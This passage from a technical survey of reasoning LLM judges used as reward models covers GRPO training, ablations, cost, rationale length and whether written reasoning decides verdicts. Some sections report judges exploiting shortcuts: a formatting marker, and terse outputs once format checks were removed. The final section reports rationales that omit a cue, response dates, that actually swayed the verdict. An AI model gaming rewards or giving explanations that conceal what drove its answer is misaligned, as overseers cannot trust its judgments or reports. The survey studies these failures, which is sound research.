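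3. For each of the other pairs, sample several rationales from the judge. They sampled seven.
4. Give each sample a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.
5. Update the judge so that the better samples become more likely, and repeat.

Some developers start reinforcement learning without first training the model on rationales about judging. Guo, Chi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Reasoning Model*, using about 420,000 pairs. However, their starting models already had some training in reasoning. They were small Qwen models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples written by its reasoning model R1.

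Because the reward depends only on the verdict, a judge can earn it through any shortcut that leads to the right verdict. Chen, Li and colleagues found that in about 30% of a popular set of training pairs, the rejected responses consistently contained a formatting marker that the preferred responses lacked. A judge could have learned to look for the marker and written a plausible rationale for its verdict, so the researchers removed those pairs.

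### One update, with a group of four

The usual update method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). It compares each sample with the others for the same pair of responses. If r<sub>i</sub> is the reward of sample i, its *advantage* is

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean(r<sub>1</sub>, …, r<sub>G</sub>)) / std(r<sub>1</sub>, …, r<sub>G</sub>),

where G is the number of samples and std is their standard deviation. Suppose a judge writes four rationales about the same two responses, and only the first ends in the right verdict. The rewards are 1, −1, −1 and −1, with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The first rationale gets an advantage of 1.5 / 0.87 = 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58.

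| Correct verdicts out of four | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no such sample |

A rare success therefore gets more weight than a common one. If all four verdicts are right or all four are wrong, the judge learns nothing from the pair, so pairs that are too easy or too hard waste compute.

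The advantage applies to every token in the sample. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated judge divided by its probability when the judge wrote it. Training maximizes the average of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

minus a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. The clip function limits ρ to a range, which RM-R1 set at 0.8 to 1.2. If a token in the successful rationale had a probability of 0.50, raising it to 0.60 increases the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. This stops a few lucky samples from changing the judge too much at once.

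Because there are only two possible verdicts, a worthless rationale followed by a guess earns the full reward half the time, and the update then reinforces every sentence in the rationale. Over many pairs, training should still favor useful reasoning, because it leads to the correct verdict more often than guessing does. Some developers also reward sound critiques separately.

The formula also gives a rough check on how far to trust the ablations in this literature. Adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. Rewards of 1 and 0 should therefore train the same judge as rewards of 1 and −1, provided every sample contains a verdict. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried both in *J1* with an 8B Llama model. With the negative reward, accuracy fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on FollowBenchEval, a test with 205 pairs, and rose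 from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench. They read the overall result as a slight disadvantage for negative rewards, but it looks more like chance. Other differences of a few points on small benchmarks may also be due to chance.

### What the judges learn to write

RM-R1 tells the judge to classify the task first. For a chat task, the judge writes a rubric with weights, justifies it and compares the responses against it. For mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, it solves the problem before looking for errors in the responses. Prompts to write a rubric or solve the problem first also did well in the *REIFE* study, where a general request for an explanation did not help.

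In one of Chen, Li and colleagues' examples, the task was to list the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained with reinforcement learning but without the stronger model's rationales wrote a rubric about relevance, range and clarity. It chose the response that listed more symptoms, some of them wrong. RM-R1 gave accuracy the largest weight, 40%, and chose the other response.

*J1*, from Meta, leaves the form of the reasoning more open and changes the training data and the reward instead. Its 22,000 training pairs are all synthetic. For chat prompts, a model created the rejected response by altering the user's instruction and answering the altered version, which produced a fluent response to the wrong request. For mathematics, the rejected responses had wrong final answers. The pairs could therefore be labeled without human annotators. To reduce position bias, Whitehouse and colleagues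 showed the judge every pair in both orders. In one variant, the judge earned a reward only if it was correct in both.

In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that a judge with a long list of criteria spreads its attention too thinly. In the first turn, their *Branch-and-Rethink* judge picks one to three criteria, such as logical reasoning or safety, from a fixed list and notes specific problems in each response. In the second turn, it rereads the responses with those problems in mind and gives a verdict.

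To enforce this format, the reward is 0 for a right verdict, −10 for a wrong one and −100 for a malformed output. If a group of four has one right verdict, two wrong ones and one malformed output, the mean is −30 and the advantages are 0.74, 0.49, 0.49 and −1.72. The wrong verdicts get positive advantages because they followed the format. The judge therefore mostly learns the format early in training, and learns to judge once malformed outputs become rare.

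### Separating reasoning from data and training

A trained reasoning judge usually beats the model it started from, but it has also been trained on thousands of labelled pairs. The fair comparison is with a judge trained on the same pairs that answers without reasoning first. Guo, Chi and colleagues trained such a judge, *DirectJudge*, from the same starting models as the reasoning judges. The table gives accuracy in percent on RewardBench.

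| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectJudge 7B | 86.0 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.2 |
| Reward Reasoning Model 7B | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.7 | 90.0 | 82.2 |
| DirectJudge 32B | 96.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
| Reward Reasoning Model 32B | 94.7 | 81.1 | 90.7 | 98.3 | 91.2 |

Reasoning raised scores in mathematics and code by 10.5 points for the 7B judge and 7.4 points for the 32B judge. Its effect elsewhere was mixed, and the 32B judge lost 4 points on Chat Hard. By contrast, untrained Qwen3 4B gained almost 19 points on Chat Hard with thinking turned on. Preference training may give a judge that scores immediately much of the benefit of reasoning in chat, but it can't teach the judge to check an unfamiliar calculation in a single step.

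Chen, Li and colleagues made a similar comparison with a 32B Qwen2.5 model and added two benchmarks, RM-Bench and RMB. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 real-world scenarios.

| Training data and target | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 pairs, verdict only | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| 9,000 pairs, rationale and verdict | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |
| All pairs, verdict only | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
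| All pairs, rationale and verdict, then reinforcement learning | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

The original model scored 85.8 on RewardBench, so fine-tuning on verdicts alone produced 5.1 of RM-R1's 5.6-point gain there. Reasoning helped more on the other two benchmarks. The judges in the last two rows also differ in training method, since the verdict-only judge had no reinforcement learning. Both judges in the first two rows learned by imitation, so comparing them better isolates the effect of reasoning, although the rationales added information from Claude and o3.

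RM-R1's other ablation starts from the original model and adds one component at a time. Reinforcement learning with a plain prompt raised RewardBench accuracy from 85.8% to 89.5%. Adding rubrics raised it to 90.1%, sorting tasks into chat and reasoning to 90.8%, and the stronger models' rationales to 91.4%. Reinforcement learning produced two thirds of the total gain, and each of the other components added less than a percentage point, so the results support a weaker claim than Chen, Li and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient and the other parts are indispensable. The rationales did, however, reverse a loss on ordinary chat, where reinforcement learning had lowered accuracy from 95.8% to 92.5%.

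Rereading the responses affected the 14B Branch-and-Rethink judge's average score on the same three benchmarks about as much as the choice of training data did.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 84.2 |
| Both steps in a single turn | 83.3 |
| No format checks | 83.3 |
| Second turn without chosen criteria | 82.5 |
| First turn only | 81.7 |
| Without the HelpSteer3 training pairs | 82.1 |
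| Without the Skywork training pairs | 82.0 |

Stopping after the first turn lowered the judge's average by 2.5 points, slightly more than leaving out either HelpSteer3 or Skywork. Doing both steps in a single turn lowered it by only 0.9, so the rereading itself helped more than giving it a separate turn. A third or fourth turn made the judge worse. The most puzzling result is that removing the format checks lowered the average by just 0.9 points, even though Jiao and colleagues report that the judge then took shortcuts, such as writing very little and giving only a final answer. They don't say how often this happened, but if it was common, most of the judge's accuracy did not depend on the long rationale.

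*J1*'s ablations compare only judges that reason, so they show only the effect of the training method. An earlier judge, EvalPlanner, was trained on the same synthetic pairs with *direct preference optimization*, which uses a fixed set of better and worse rationales instead of sampling new ones as the judge improves. Replacing that method with GRPO raised overall accuracy on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) from 54.1% to 59.8% for the 8B model and from 67.9% to 69.6% for the 70B model.

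### Learning from synthetic rationales without reinforcement learning

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results with imitation alone in *GRAM-R²*. They used 40,500 pairs with human-written feedback to train a separate 14B model that reads a pair and its label and writes a rationale for the label. This model then wrote rationales for a million labelled pairs, and they trained the judge on those rationales. In three further rounds, the judge labelled 500,000 new pairs, the rationale model explained the labels, and the judge trained on the results.

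A model that always has to justify a given label can easily produce boilerplate. Wang, Mu and colleagues therefore sampled several justifications for each pair and ranked them by

score = −log P(z | s, l) / log P(z),

where z is the justification, s is the prompt with the two responses and l is the label. Suppose two justifications both have a log probability of −40 given the pair. If a specific one has a log probability of −100 without the pair, its score is −0.4. If a generic one has −50, because it would fit almost any pair, its score is −0.8, and the specific one wins.

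The GRAM-R² paper also compares its judge with a scalar model and a standard generative model trained on the same labelled pairs, all from Llama 3.1 8B. On RM-Bench, the scalar model scored 76.0%, the generative one 79.2% and GRAM-R² 85.7%. On JudgeBench, they scored 74.4%, 76.9% and 81.0%. This is one of the few comparisons of scalar and generative models with matched data and size, and the generative model scored 2 to 3 points higher. GRAM-R²'s larger gain can't be credited to reasoning alone, because it was also trained on 1.5 million more pairs and, in a final round, on human-written feedback.

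### Reasoning and scalar models on the same benchmarks

Papers on reasoning judges usually report that they beat scalar models. That depends on the benchmark and on which scalar models they include.

| Model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 95.1 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | Scalar | 93.7 | 82.6 |
| J1 (Llama, 70B) | Reasoning | 93.3 | 82.7 |
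| RM-R1 (DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 32B) | Reasoning | 90.9 | 83.9 |
| Branch-and-Rethink (Qwen3-8B) | Reasoning | 91.0 | 85.0 |
| Branch-and-Rethink (Qwen3-14B) | Reasoning | 92.1 | 85.9 |

The reasoning judges look much better on RM-Bench than INF-ORM, the strongest scalar baseline Jiao and colleagues used. Most of the gap is in mathematics and code. INF-ORM gets 65.6% on the mathematics pairs and the 32B RM-R1 gets 91.8%, but their safety scores are close, at 94.8% and 95.4%.

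Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model from a 2025 project on curating preference data at scale, closes most of the gap with judges that reason. It has the same starting model as the smaller Branch-and-Rethink judge, so the two are unusually easy to compare. The scalar model scores 2.7 points higher on RewardBench and 2.4 lower on RM-Bench, without writing anything. Their training data differ, so this isn't a clean test of reasoning either, but it does show that better data can bring a scalar model to about the level of a judge that reasons at length.

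The PPE benchmark tests agreement with human preferences separately from correctness. On human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a 27B scalar model from DeepSeek agreed with people 68.3% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the 70B *J1*. On pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, *J1* scored 72.9% and the scalar model 66.7%. Overall on PPE, the scalar model scored 67.5%, while a generative model that DeepSeek trained at the same size scored 62.2%. The generative model's score rose to 65.2% with 32 samples and an extra model to weigh them.

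Rankings that combine results from different papers are unreliable because papers can report different scores for the same model. Jiao and colleagues report 84.0% on RM-Bench for the 32B Reward Reasoning Model, while Wang, Mu and colleagues report 73.1%. This 11-point gap is larger than nearly all the differences between designs described here. Differences in the prompt, the token limit or the way of extracting the verdict might explain it.

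### The cost of each reward

Jiao and colleagues timed several models on two H100 processors. A 7B scalar model took 0.015 seconds per item, and the 70B INF-ORM, also a scalar model, took 0.25 seconds. Among the reasoning models, the 7B RM-R1 took 5.1 seconds, the 8B Branch-and-Rethink judge took 9.5, and the 14B version took 15.9. The 8B judge took about 38 times as long as INF-ORM, which is almost nine times its size.

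Both they and Chen, Li and colleagues answer that training software can hide the delay. The policy can generate the next batch of responses while the judge works on the current one, so a step takes only as long as the slower task. The developer still has to pay for the processors that run the judge. The argument is stronger for best-of-N selection or for labelling a dataset once, where no policy is waiting and each verdict stays useful.

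The number of tokens per reward also depends on whether the judge is pairwise or pointwise. The pairwise versions of *J1* settled at around 500 tokens per rationale and the pointwise version at 300 to 400. GRPO needs a reward for every response in a group. At these lengths, scoring a group of eight takes about 2,800 tokens with the pointwise judge and about 14,000 with a pairwise judge that compares all 28 pairs. Other methods, such as Think-RM, train judges to write far more.

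### From pairwise choices to rewards

Most reasoning judges pick the better of two responses, but the policy's training algorithm needs a number for each one. Guo, Chi and colleagues used the Elo system from chess to turn wins and losses into ratings. In their training run, they compared each of eight responses with four randomly chosen others. That makes 32 comparisons, four more than comparing every pair once. A knockout tournament finds only the best response, but it takes just n − 1 comparisons for n responses. In a best-of-8 test on mathematics, the tournament's choices were right 90.0% of the time and Elo's 90.3%.

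Another solution is to train a pointwise judge. *J1* does this without any human scores. The judge rates each response in a pair separately from 0 to 10, and both ratings earn a reward if the better response gets the higher one. Such a judge has no position bias between the two responses, but it can give both the same score. Whitehouse and colleagues compared these ties with the pairwise judge's *flips*, where the verdict changes when the responses swap places. The table shows their results on PPE's correctness pairs, in percent. The last column shows accuracy, counting a tie as half right and averaging a pairwise judge's results over both orders.

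| J1 judge | Consistently right | Flips or ties | Accuracy with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B pairwise | 39.1 | 36.8 | 58.8 |
| 8B pairwise, consistency reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 58.3 |
| 8B pointwise | 53.8 | 9.4 | 58.5 |
| 70B pairwise | 61.2 | 21.9 | 72.6 |
| 70B pointwise | 65.0 | 13.7 | 71.9 |

The pointwise judges are clearly better on the stricter measure in the first column, which Whitehouse and colleagues emphasize. But a judge that guesses at random gets only 25% on that measure if it guesses separately for each order, and up to 50% if it scores each response once. With half credit, the three 8B judges are practically equal. The consistency reward and the pointwise format made verdicts more stable but not more accurate. Stability still has some value in training, because a tie gives the policy no signal about the difference between two responses, while a verdict that depends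 on position can train the policy on a false one. Averaging the scores from several rationales also breaks many of the ties.

Using the probability of the verdict token as the reward would avoid comparing every pair, but that probability is nearly always close to 0 or 1 after a rationale. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, found that this wastes the judge's ability. Their generative model ranked responses much better than a scalar model trained on the same labels, yet a policy trained on its token probabilities did only slightly better. In August 2026 they proposed *ranking-based reward construction*, which ignores the probabilities and counts wins:

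r(x, o<sub>i</sub>) = α · (number of other responses that o<sub>i</sub> beats),

where o<sub>i</sub> is a response to prompt x and α is a scaling factor. If A beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D, then with α = 1 the rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

Judges' pairwise results can also form a cycle. Suppose A beats every other response, and with eight votes per pair, B beats C by 7 to 1, C beats D by 6 to 2, and D beats B by 5 to 3. B, C and D then have one win each. The method applies the results with the largest margins first. It places B above C and then C above D. This puts B above D, so the method discards D's 5-to-3 win over B. A, B, C and D again receive rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

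Counting wins only loosely reflects how much better one response is than another, although Wang, Zhu and colleagues say that a good reward should also reflect this and that counting wins achieves it. Whenever the judge produces a full ranking of four responses, the rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0, however much better the best response is than the worst. GRPO then turns them into the same four advantages, so four nearly identical responses would push the policy as hard as four very different ones.

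A second version compares each response with a fixed set of *anchors*, which are responses from a reference model. If every response beats every anchor, all the responses get the same reward, so this version can show when a group has no important differences. Anchors reduce the number of comparisons only when the group is large or there are very few anchors, although Wang, Zhu and colleagues present them as a way to save comparisons. Eight responses and eight anchors need 64 comparisons, more than twice the 28 needed to compare the responses with each other.

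An 8B Llama policy was trained with rewards from 8B models. The table gives its scores on AlpacaEval2, where a model judge compares responses to general instructions, and on 500 mathematics problems. In these runs, the policy itself reasoned before responding.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval2 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 42.0 |
| Generative model, verdict probability after reasoning | 35.8 | 41.2 |
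| Generative model, verdict probability without reasoning | 35.1 | 43.6 |
| Generative model, wins within the group | 38.7 | 46.4 |
| Generative model, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes per comparison | 41.3 | 48.6 |

Counting wins helped far more than reasoning did. When scores came from token probabilities instead, the judge's reasoning made almost no difference on AlpacaEval2, and the policy did worse in mathematics. The main comparison doesn't include a judge that counts wins but gives its verdicts without reasoning, which would take a fraction of the compute. It also doesn't convert the scalar model's scores into ranks, so some of the improvement over that model may come from the ranking rather than the reasoning.

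## How long the reasoning should be

To decide how long a judge's rationale should be, a developer needs to know how much the extra tokens improve accuracy. This question is separate from whether the length of a response biases the judge that reads it, which it can.

### From 43 tokens to 982

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained three judges that differ mainly in how much they write. They had a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, score responses from 0 to 9 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the rationales from each setting. They measured each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b's high-effort scores using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and is multiplied by 100 here.

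| Effort | Average thinking tokens | Agreement | Gain per 100 added tokens | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 | – | 125,000 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 | 3.9 | 165,000 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 | 0.43 | 164,000 |

The gain per added token was about nine times as large between low and medium effort as between medium and high. The gain per doubling of length also fell, from 2.8 points to 1.5.

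The low-effort judge had about 40,000 fewer training examples than the other two because Liu and colleagues kept only examples on which the larger model reached the same decision as it did at high effort. The missing examples were probably the hard cases. The other two judges had almost equal amounts of data, so the comparison between them is fairer. But the high-effort judge learned from the same kind of rationale that produced the test labels, and some of its lead may come from that similarity. The medium score also needs to be checked against the raw data, because the paper reports the same figure, 85.99, for an 8B judge trained differently.

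Model size can substitute for some of the reasoning. A 14B judge that gave only a score reached 87.8, higher than the 8B judge with 200 tokens of thinking. These results did not predict how well the judges worked as rewards for a policy, where reasoning mattered much more.

### Length and difficulty

A developer can't find the best length by comparing a judge's accuracy on long and short rationales, because judges tend to write more about hard items. Suppose a judge writes 300 tokens on easy pairs and is right 95% of the time, and writes 1,500 on hard pairs and is right 70% of the time. It makes errors more often when it writes more, even if stopping it early would lower its accuracy on the hard pairs to 60%.

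When training a policy with a judge that only picks a winner, *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu et al., 2025) divides the reward for a win by the number of tokens in the judge's rationale, because long reasoning often means a close comparison. A win after 500 tokens counts twice as much as a win after 1,000.

They also ran an experiment that controlled for difficulty. For each training pair, they sampled ten rationales from the reasoning model QwQ-32B and discarded those that ended in the wrong verdict. They then trained one judge on the longest remaining rationale for each pair and another on the shortest. The judge trained on the longest was more accurate on every benchmark, though it also wrote more. Difficulty can't explain the difference, because both judges saw the same pairs. But the longest rationales probably also contain more checks, which could explain it. To isolate length, they would have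 had to pad or compress the same rationale without adding or removing a check.

*Reward Reasoning Model* tested the effect of reasoning length by cutting off a judge's thinking at a token limit and making it answer. At 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, higher limits gave higher accuracy on RewardBench. The test compares each judge with itself on the same items, but it partly measures the harm done by the interruption. A judge that had learned to reason briefly might do better with 500 tokens than one that is cut off after 500.

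### One long rationale or sixteen short ones

With the same number of tokens, a judge can reason *sequentially*, writing one long rationale, or *in parallel*, writing several short ones and taking a majority vote. Hong and colleagues compared the two using judges trained from Llama 3.1 8B on the same 6,000 pairs. Some judges learned from short rationales, either written by humans or taken from the explanations QwQ-32B gave after it finished thinking. Others learned from the thinking itself. The table gives percent accuracy, with average tokens per verdict in parentheses.

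| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, human examples | 80.8 (113) | 67.8 (102) | 72.0 (101) |
| Short, human examples, 16 votes | 81.8 (1,597) | 68.1 (1,535) | 72.2 (1,597) |
| Short, QwQ explanations | 78.3 (453) | 67.5 (401) | 72.0 (411) |
| Short, QwQ explanations, 16 votes | 79.3 (6,767) | 68.6 (6,341) | 72.2 (6,529) |
| Long | 85.4 (2,267) | 75.2 (3,229) | 71.5 (1,588) |
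| Long, then reinforcement learning | 86.4 (1,423) | 75.1 (1,799) | 73.3 (1,125) |

Voting over sixteen judgments never raised accuracy by more than about a point. The long-reasoning judge in the last row used roughly as many tokens as the vote among judges trained on human examples, and it was about 4.5 points more accurate on RewardBench and 7 on RM-Bench. It was only about a point better on HelpSteer3, whose preferences are more ordinary. The long-reasoning judge had most of its gains on the harder benchmarks before reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning isn't the reason for them.

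The long rationales also differed in content. QwQ-32B's thinking includes the attempts and corrections that led to its conclusion, while its explanations report the conclusion. A judge that imitates the explanations may learn to state reasons but not how to find them.

A short calculation shows why voting can add so little. If a judge reaches the right verdict on an item with probability q, and its samples are independent, a majority of five is right with probability

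Σ<sub>k=3..5</sub> C(5, k) · q<sup>k</sup> · (1 − q)<sup>5−k</sup>,

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the five votes. This is 0.84 when q is 0.7 and 0.16 when q is 0.3. Voting amplifies whichever verdict the judge usually reaches, so if half the items are of each kind, accuracy stays at 50%. Better reasoning can raise q itself.

Voting helped somewhat more in *Reward Reasoning Model*, whose judges already wrote long rationales. Sixteen votes raised the 7B judge's RewardBench score from 82.2% to 84.8% and the 32B judge's from 91.2% to 91.9%. When the 32B judge picked the best of 32 responses, five votes per comparison raised its accuracy from 77.4% to 79.7%.

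Studies of general problem solving disagree about whether tokens are better spent on longer reasoning or on several parallel samples. *L1* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to control how long a model reasons, found that voting across samples was almost always worse than longer reasoning at the same budget. *Scaling over Scaling* (2025) found the opposite. On competition mathematics, a 1.5B model got 53.3% with 32 parallel samples but only 30.0% with the same budget spent sequentially, no better than its starting accuracy. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that prompting models to wait and think more sometimes made them less accurate, while parallel sampling did not.

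The findings may conflict partly because length is added in different ways. Training can teach a model how to use more tokens, but prompting it to continue after it has reached a conclusion may only lead it to abandon a right answer. Repeated checking and refinement also combines well with parallel sampling. On programming problems, *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports about 49% accuracy from refinement at 160,000 tokens, and 45% from parallel samples. Refinement alone leveled off at about 55%, and adding parallel samples raised accuracy to 61%, at 7.6 million tokens. Parallel samples also finish sooner than refinement does.

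### Breadth and depth

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Length Scaling* that the kind of reasoning matters more than its length. They distinguish *breadth*, how many criteria a judge covers, from *depth*, how soundly it checks each one.

To build training examples, a language model split ordinary rationales into units, each with a criterion, a judgment and a small verdict. Broad rationales combined the units from independent samples, with duplicates removed. For deep rationales, a model solved the task itself, then used its solution to rewrite the judgments on about three criteria. A mixed judge learned from broad rationales for matters of preference and from deep ones for questions with a correct answer. All the judges started from Qwen3-8B-Base and trained on 9,000 rationales, then on 21,000 examples with reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy over five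 benchmarks, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Rationales in training | Preference | Correctness | Tokens per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2 → 68.9 | 72.2 → 76.4 | – |
| Broad | 69.3 → 71.0 | 70.2 → 71.5 | 824 |
| Deep | 65.9 → 71.0 | 72.8 → 77.7 | 702 |
| Mixed | 70.0 → 72.6 | 73.5 → 78.7 | 731 |

The broad judge wrote the most, yet it ended 6.2 points behind the deep judge on correctness. This is good evidence that extra tokens don't help when they go to the wrong task. The evidence that breadth helps with preferences is weaker, because the broad judge's 3.4-point lead disappeared after reinforcement learning. The paper's token counts also leave out the judge trained on ordinary rationales, so that judge may not have been compared with the other three at equal length.

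Two of the paper's cases show how the broad and deep judges differ. A user asked in Japanese whether Afghanistan was a puppet of Pakistan, and one response was in English. The broad judge had a criterion for language and rejected that response, while the deep judge focused on the history and preferred it. On a chemistry question, the deep judge worked out which reaction would occur and chose the right response. The broad judge preferred the wrong one because it discussed more of the options.

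More criteria didn't always help either. When Zhang and colleagues merged four rationales, keeping only the ten most frequent criteria worked better than keeping them all. Criteria that appear in only one sample may be irrelevant to the task.

### When more effort makes a judge worse

Raising a reasoning model's effort setting doesn't reliably improve its judgments. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation* (2025) had models judge how well software tests covered their targets. GPT-OSS 120B's error rose from 14.0 at low effort to 15.8 at high effort, and GPT-5 Nano's rose from 9.7 to 17.0 at six times the cost. GPT-5 Mini did best at high effort and worst at medium.

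Grayzel (2026) found in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* that the same GPT-OSS model benefited greatly from more effort when it graded Olympiad proofs against a reference solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human pass/fail decisions on 84.0% of 200 proofs at both its default and high settings, but the high setting cost $28.61 instead of $7.07. Failing every proof would have matched 71.5% of those decisions. Grayzel concludes that the effect of effort depends on the model. The opposite results for GPT-OSS suggest that it also depends on the task.

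*OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests judges of agents that operate computers, found that models sometimes did better with no reasoning than with a little. More reasoning effort also made two GPT-5.6 models worse at judging whether a subgoal was feasible, because they became too optimistic. In some cases, though, raising the effort was a cheaper option than using a larger model. The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra at maximum effort slightly outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort and cost 22% less.

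On general reasoning tasks, accuracy typically rises with length, peaks and then falls, according to *SmartThinker* (2026). *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) attributes this *overthinking* to training rewards that depend on the answer but not on the length, so a model isn't penalized for continuing. Such rewards don't always lengthen reasoning, though. In *Think-RM*, reinforcement learning with no length penalty shortened the judge's rationales on RM-Bench by 44% and left its accuracy almost unchanged. The judge had earlier been trained on the longest rationales available, so its own had plenty of room to shrink.

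### Length penalties and unfinished rationales

Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, added a length penalty to the reward. Their models assign probabilities to a list of options, for tasks such as verifying an agent's work. The reward for a rationale of L tokens is

S(after) − S(before) − 0.0001 · max(0, L − B),

where S measures the quality of the probabilities before and after reasoning, and B is a token budget. A rationale that runs 1,000 tokens over budget loses 0.1. The table shows results for the 4B model. In DecisionPivot, the last column, questions come in pairs that differ in one detail that changes the answer, and the model must get both right.

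| Training | Average tokens | Accuracy on held-out items | Finished within 4,096 tokens | DecisionPivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 1,140 | 74.4% | 89.5% | 60.4% |
| Budget of 512 | 511 | 74.6% | 99.7% | 52.9% |
| Budget of 2,048 | 677 | 74.3% | 99.3% | 59.2% |
| Budget of 3,072 | 722 | 74.8% | 99.3% | 59.9% |
| No length penalty | 1,186 | 74.5% | 91.6% | 61.7% |

On the held-out items, the tightest budget halved the length of the reasoning without lowering accuracy. On DecisionPivot, which requires longer calculations, it lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. With the 2,048-token budget, accuracy rose by 2.5 points on DecisionPivot items where the model had originally written fewer than 512 tokens, and fell by 5.9 points where it had written 2,048 to 4,095.

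The 9B model's longer rationales did not make it more accurate. Before reinforcement learning, it finished only 45.9% of its rationales on the held-out items, partly because it got stuck in repetitive loops. Training with a budget of 3,072 raised that share to 93.9% and cut the average length from 2,494 tokens to 868, while accuracy stayed at about 80%. On the DecisionPivot items that it had previously failed to finish, accuracy rose by 7.3 points.

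Zhuang and colleagues' software closes an unfinished rationale and reads the probabilities anyway, but a judge that gives its verdict as text may never produce one. Before reinforcement learning, 5% to 10% of the outputs from Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges were malformed, often because they repeated themselves or never stopped. Most of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from reducing this to under 1%.

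How the experimenter handles missing verdicts can change a judge's measured accuracy. If a judge is right on 90% of the items it finishes but fails to finish 5% of all items, its accuracy is 90% when unfinished items are dropped and 85.5% when they count as wrong. Dropping them can make long reasoning look better than it is, because hard items are more likely to exhaust the token limit. Grayzel reran the calls that returned no readable score, which were under 2% of the total. This keeps the hard items in the results but gives the judge another chance to write a rationale that fits within the limit.

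## Whether the written reasoning decides the verdict

Writing the reasons first allows them to affect the verdict but doesn't ensure that they do. The judge has read both responses before it starts writing, and its internal state may already favor one of them. It can then write 1,000 tokens of reasons that fit this preference and give the same verdict it would have given without them.

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what actually determined the answer. An unfaithful rationale may still be persuasive, and the verdict that follows it may still be right. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, write the condition for a judge's explanation as

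Pr(ranking | texts, explanation) = Pr(ranking | texts).

This formula doesn't suit reasoning-first judges. If a judge gives a low score whenever its rationale mentions a fault and a high score whenever the rationale omits it, the rationale decides the score, but the condition fails because knowing the rationale changes the probability of each score. Researchers therefore rely on practical tests.

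One test is to alter the rationale and have the judge give its verdict from the altered text. If the verdict never changes, it didn't depend on the rationale. A changed verdict doesn't prove that the reasoning decided it, because most rationales state their conclusion and the judge may only be copying it. The experimenter therefore has to remove any words that reveal the verdict. Xu ran into the same problem when trying to measure a judge's uncertainty from its token probabilities, because the verdict field came after a reasoning field that had already stated the verdict.

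Another test is to stop the rationale early and ask for a verdict. If the verdict is the same after one sentence as after twenty, the last nineteen didn't change it. But a verdict forced too soon may only reflect which response came first, as Villuri and colleagues' work on first tokens suggests.

Researchers can also add a cue that should not affect the verdict and check whether the rationale mentions it. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labeled responses as written in 2025 or in 1950. The judges consistently favored the responses labeled 2025, but their explanations did not mention the dates.

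Experiments on order also test faithfulness. Accuracy rose by 7.9 points when Mahmud moved a short reason ahead of the verdict, so the reasons must have influenced at least some verdicts. Equal accuracy in both orders is harder to interpret. The verdicts may have been determined before the judge wrote its reasons, or the reasons may have corrected as many verdicts as they made wrong.

### Fact verification in both orders

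In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) compared the two orders on AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence and human-written justifications. Each model read a claim and its evidence, then returned a verdict (supported or refuted) and a justification. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Verdict first | Justification first |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 69.7 | 72.5 |
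| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 89.5 | 88.0 |
| LLaDA-8B | 86.2 | 89.0 |

The order made little difference. The largest gap, 2.8 points, amounts to about a dozen claims, and Devasier ran each model only once. Qwen3-8B had thinking enabled, so it reasoned before answering in both formats. LLaMA is the only ordinary score-first judge in the table, and it may have barely distinguished true claims from false ones. Devasier's separate accuracies for true and false claims in a later test imply that about 71% of the claims were false, so a model that labeled every claim false would have been as accurate as LLaMA.

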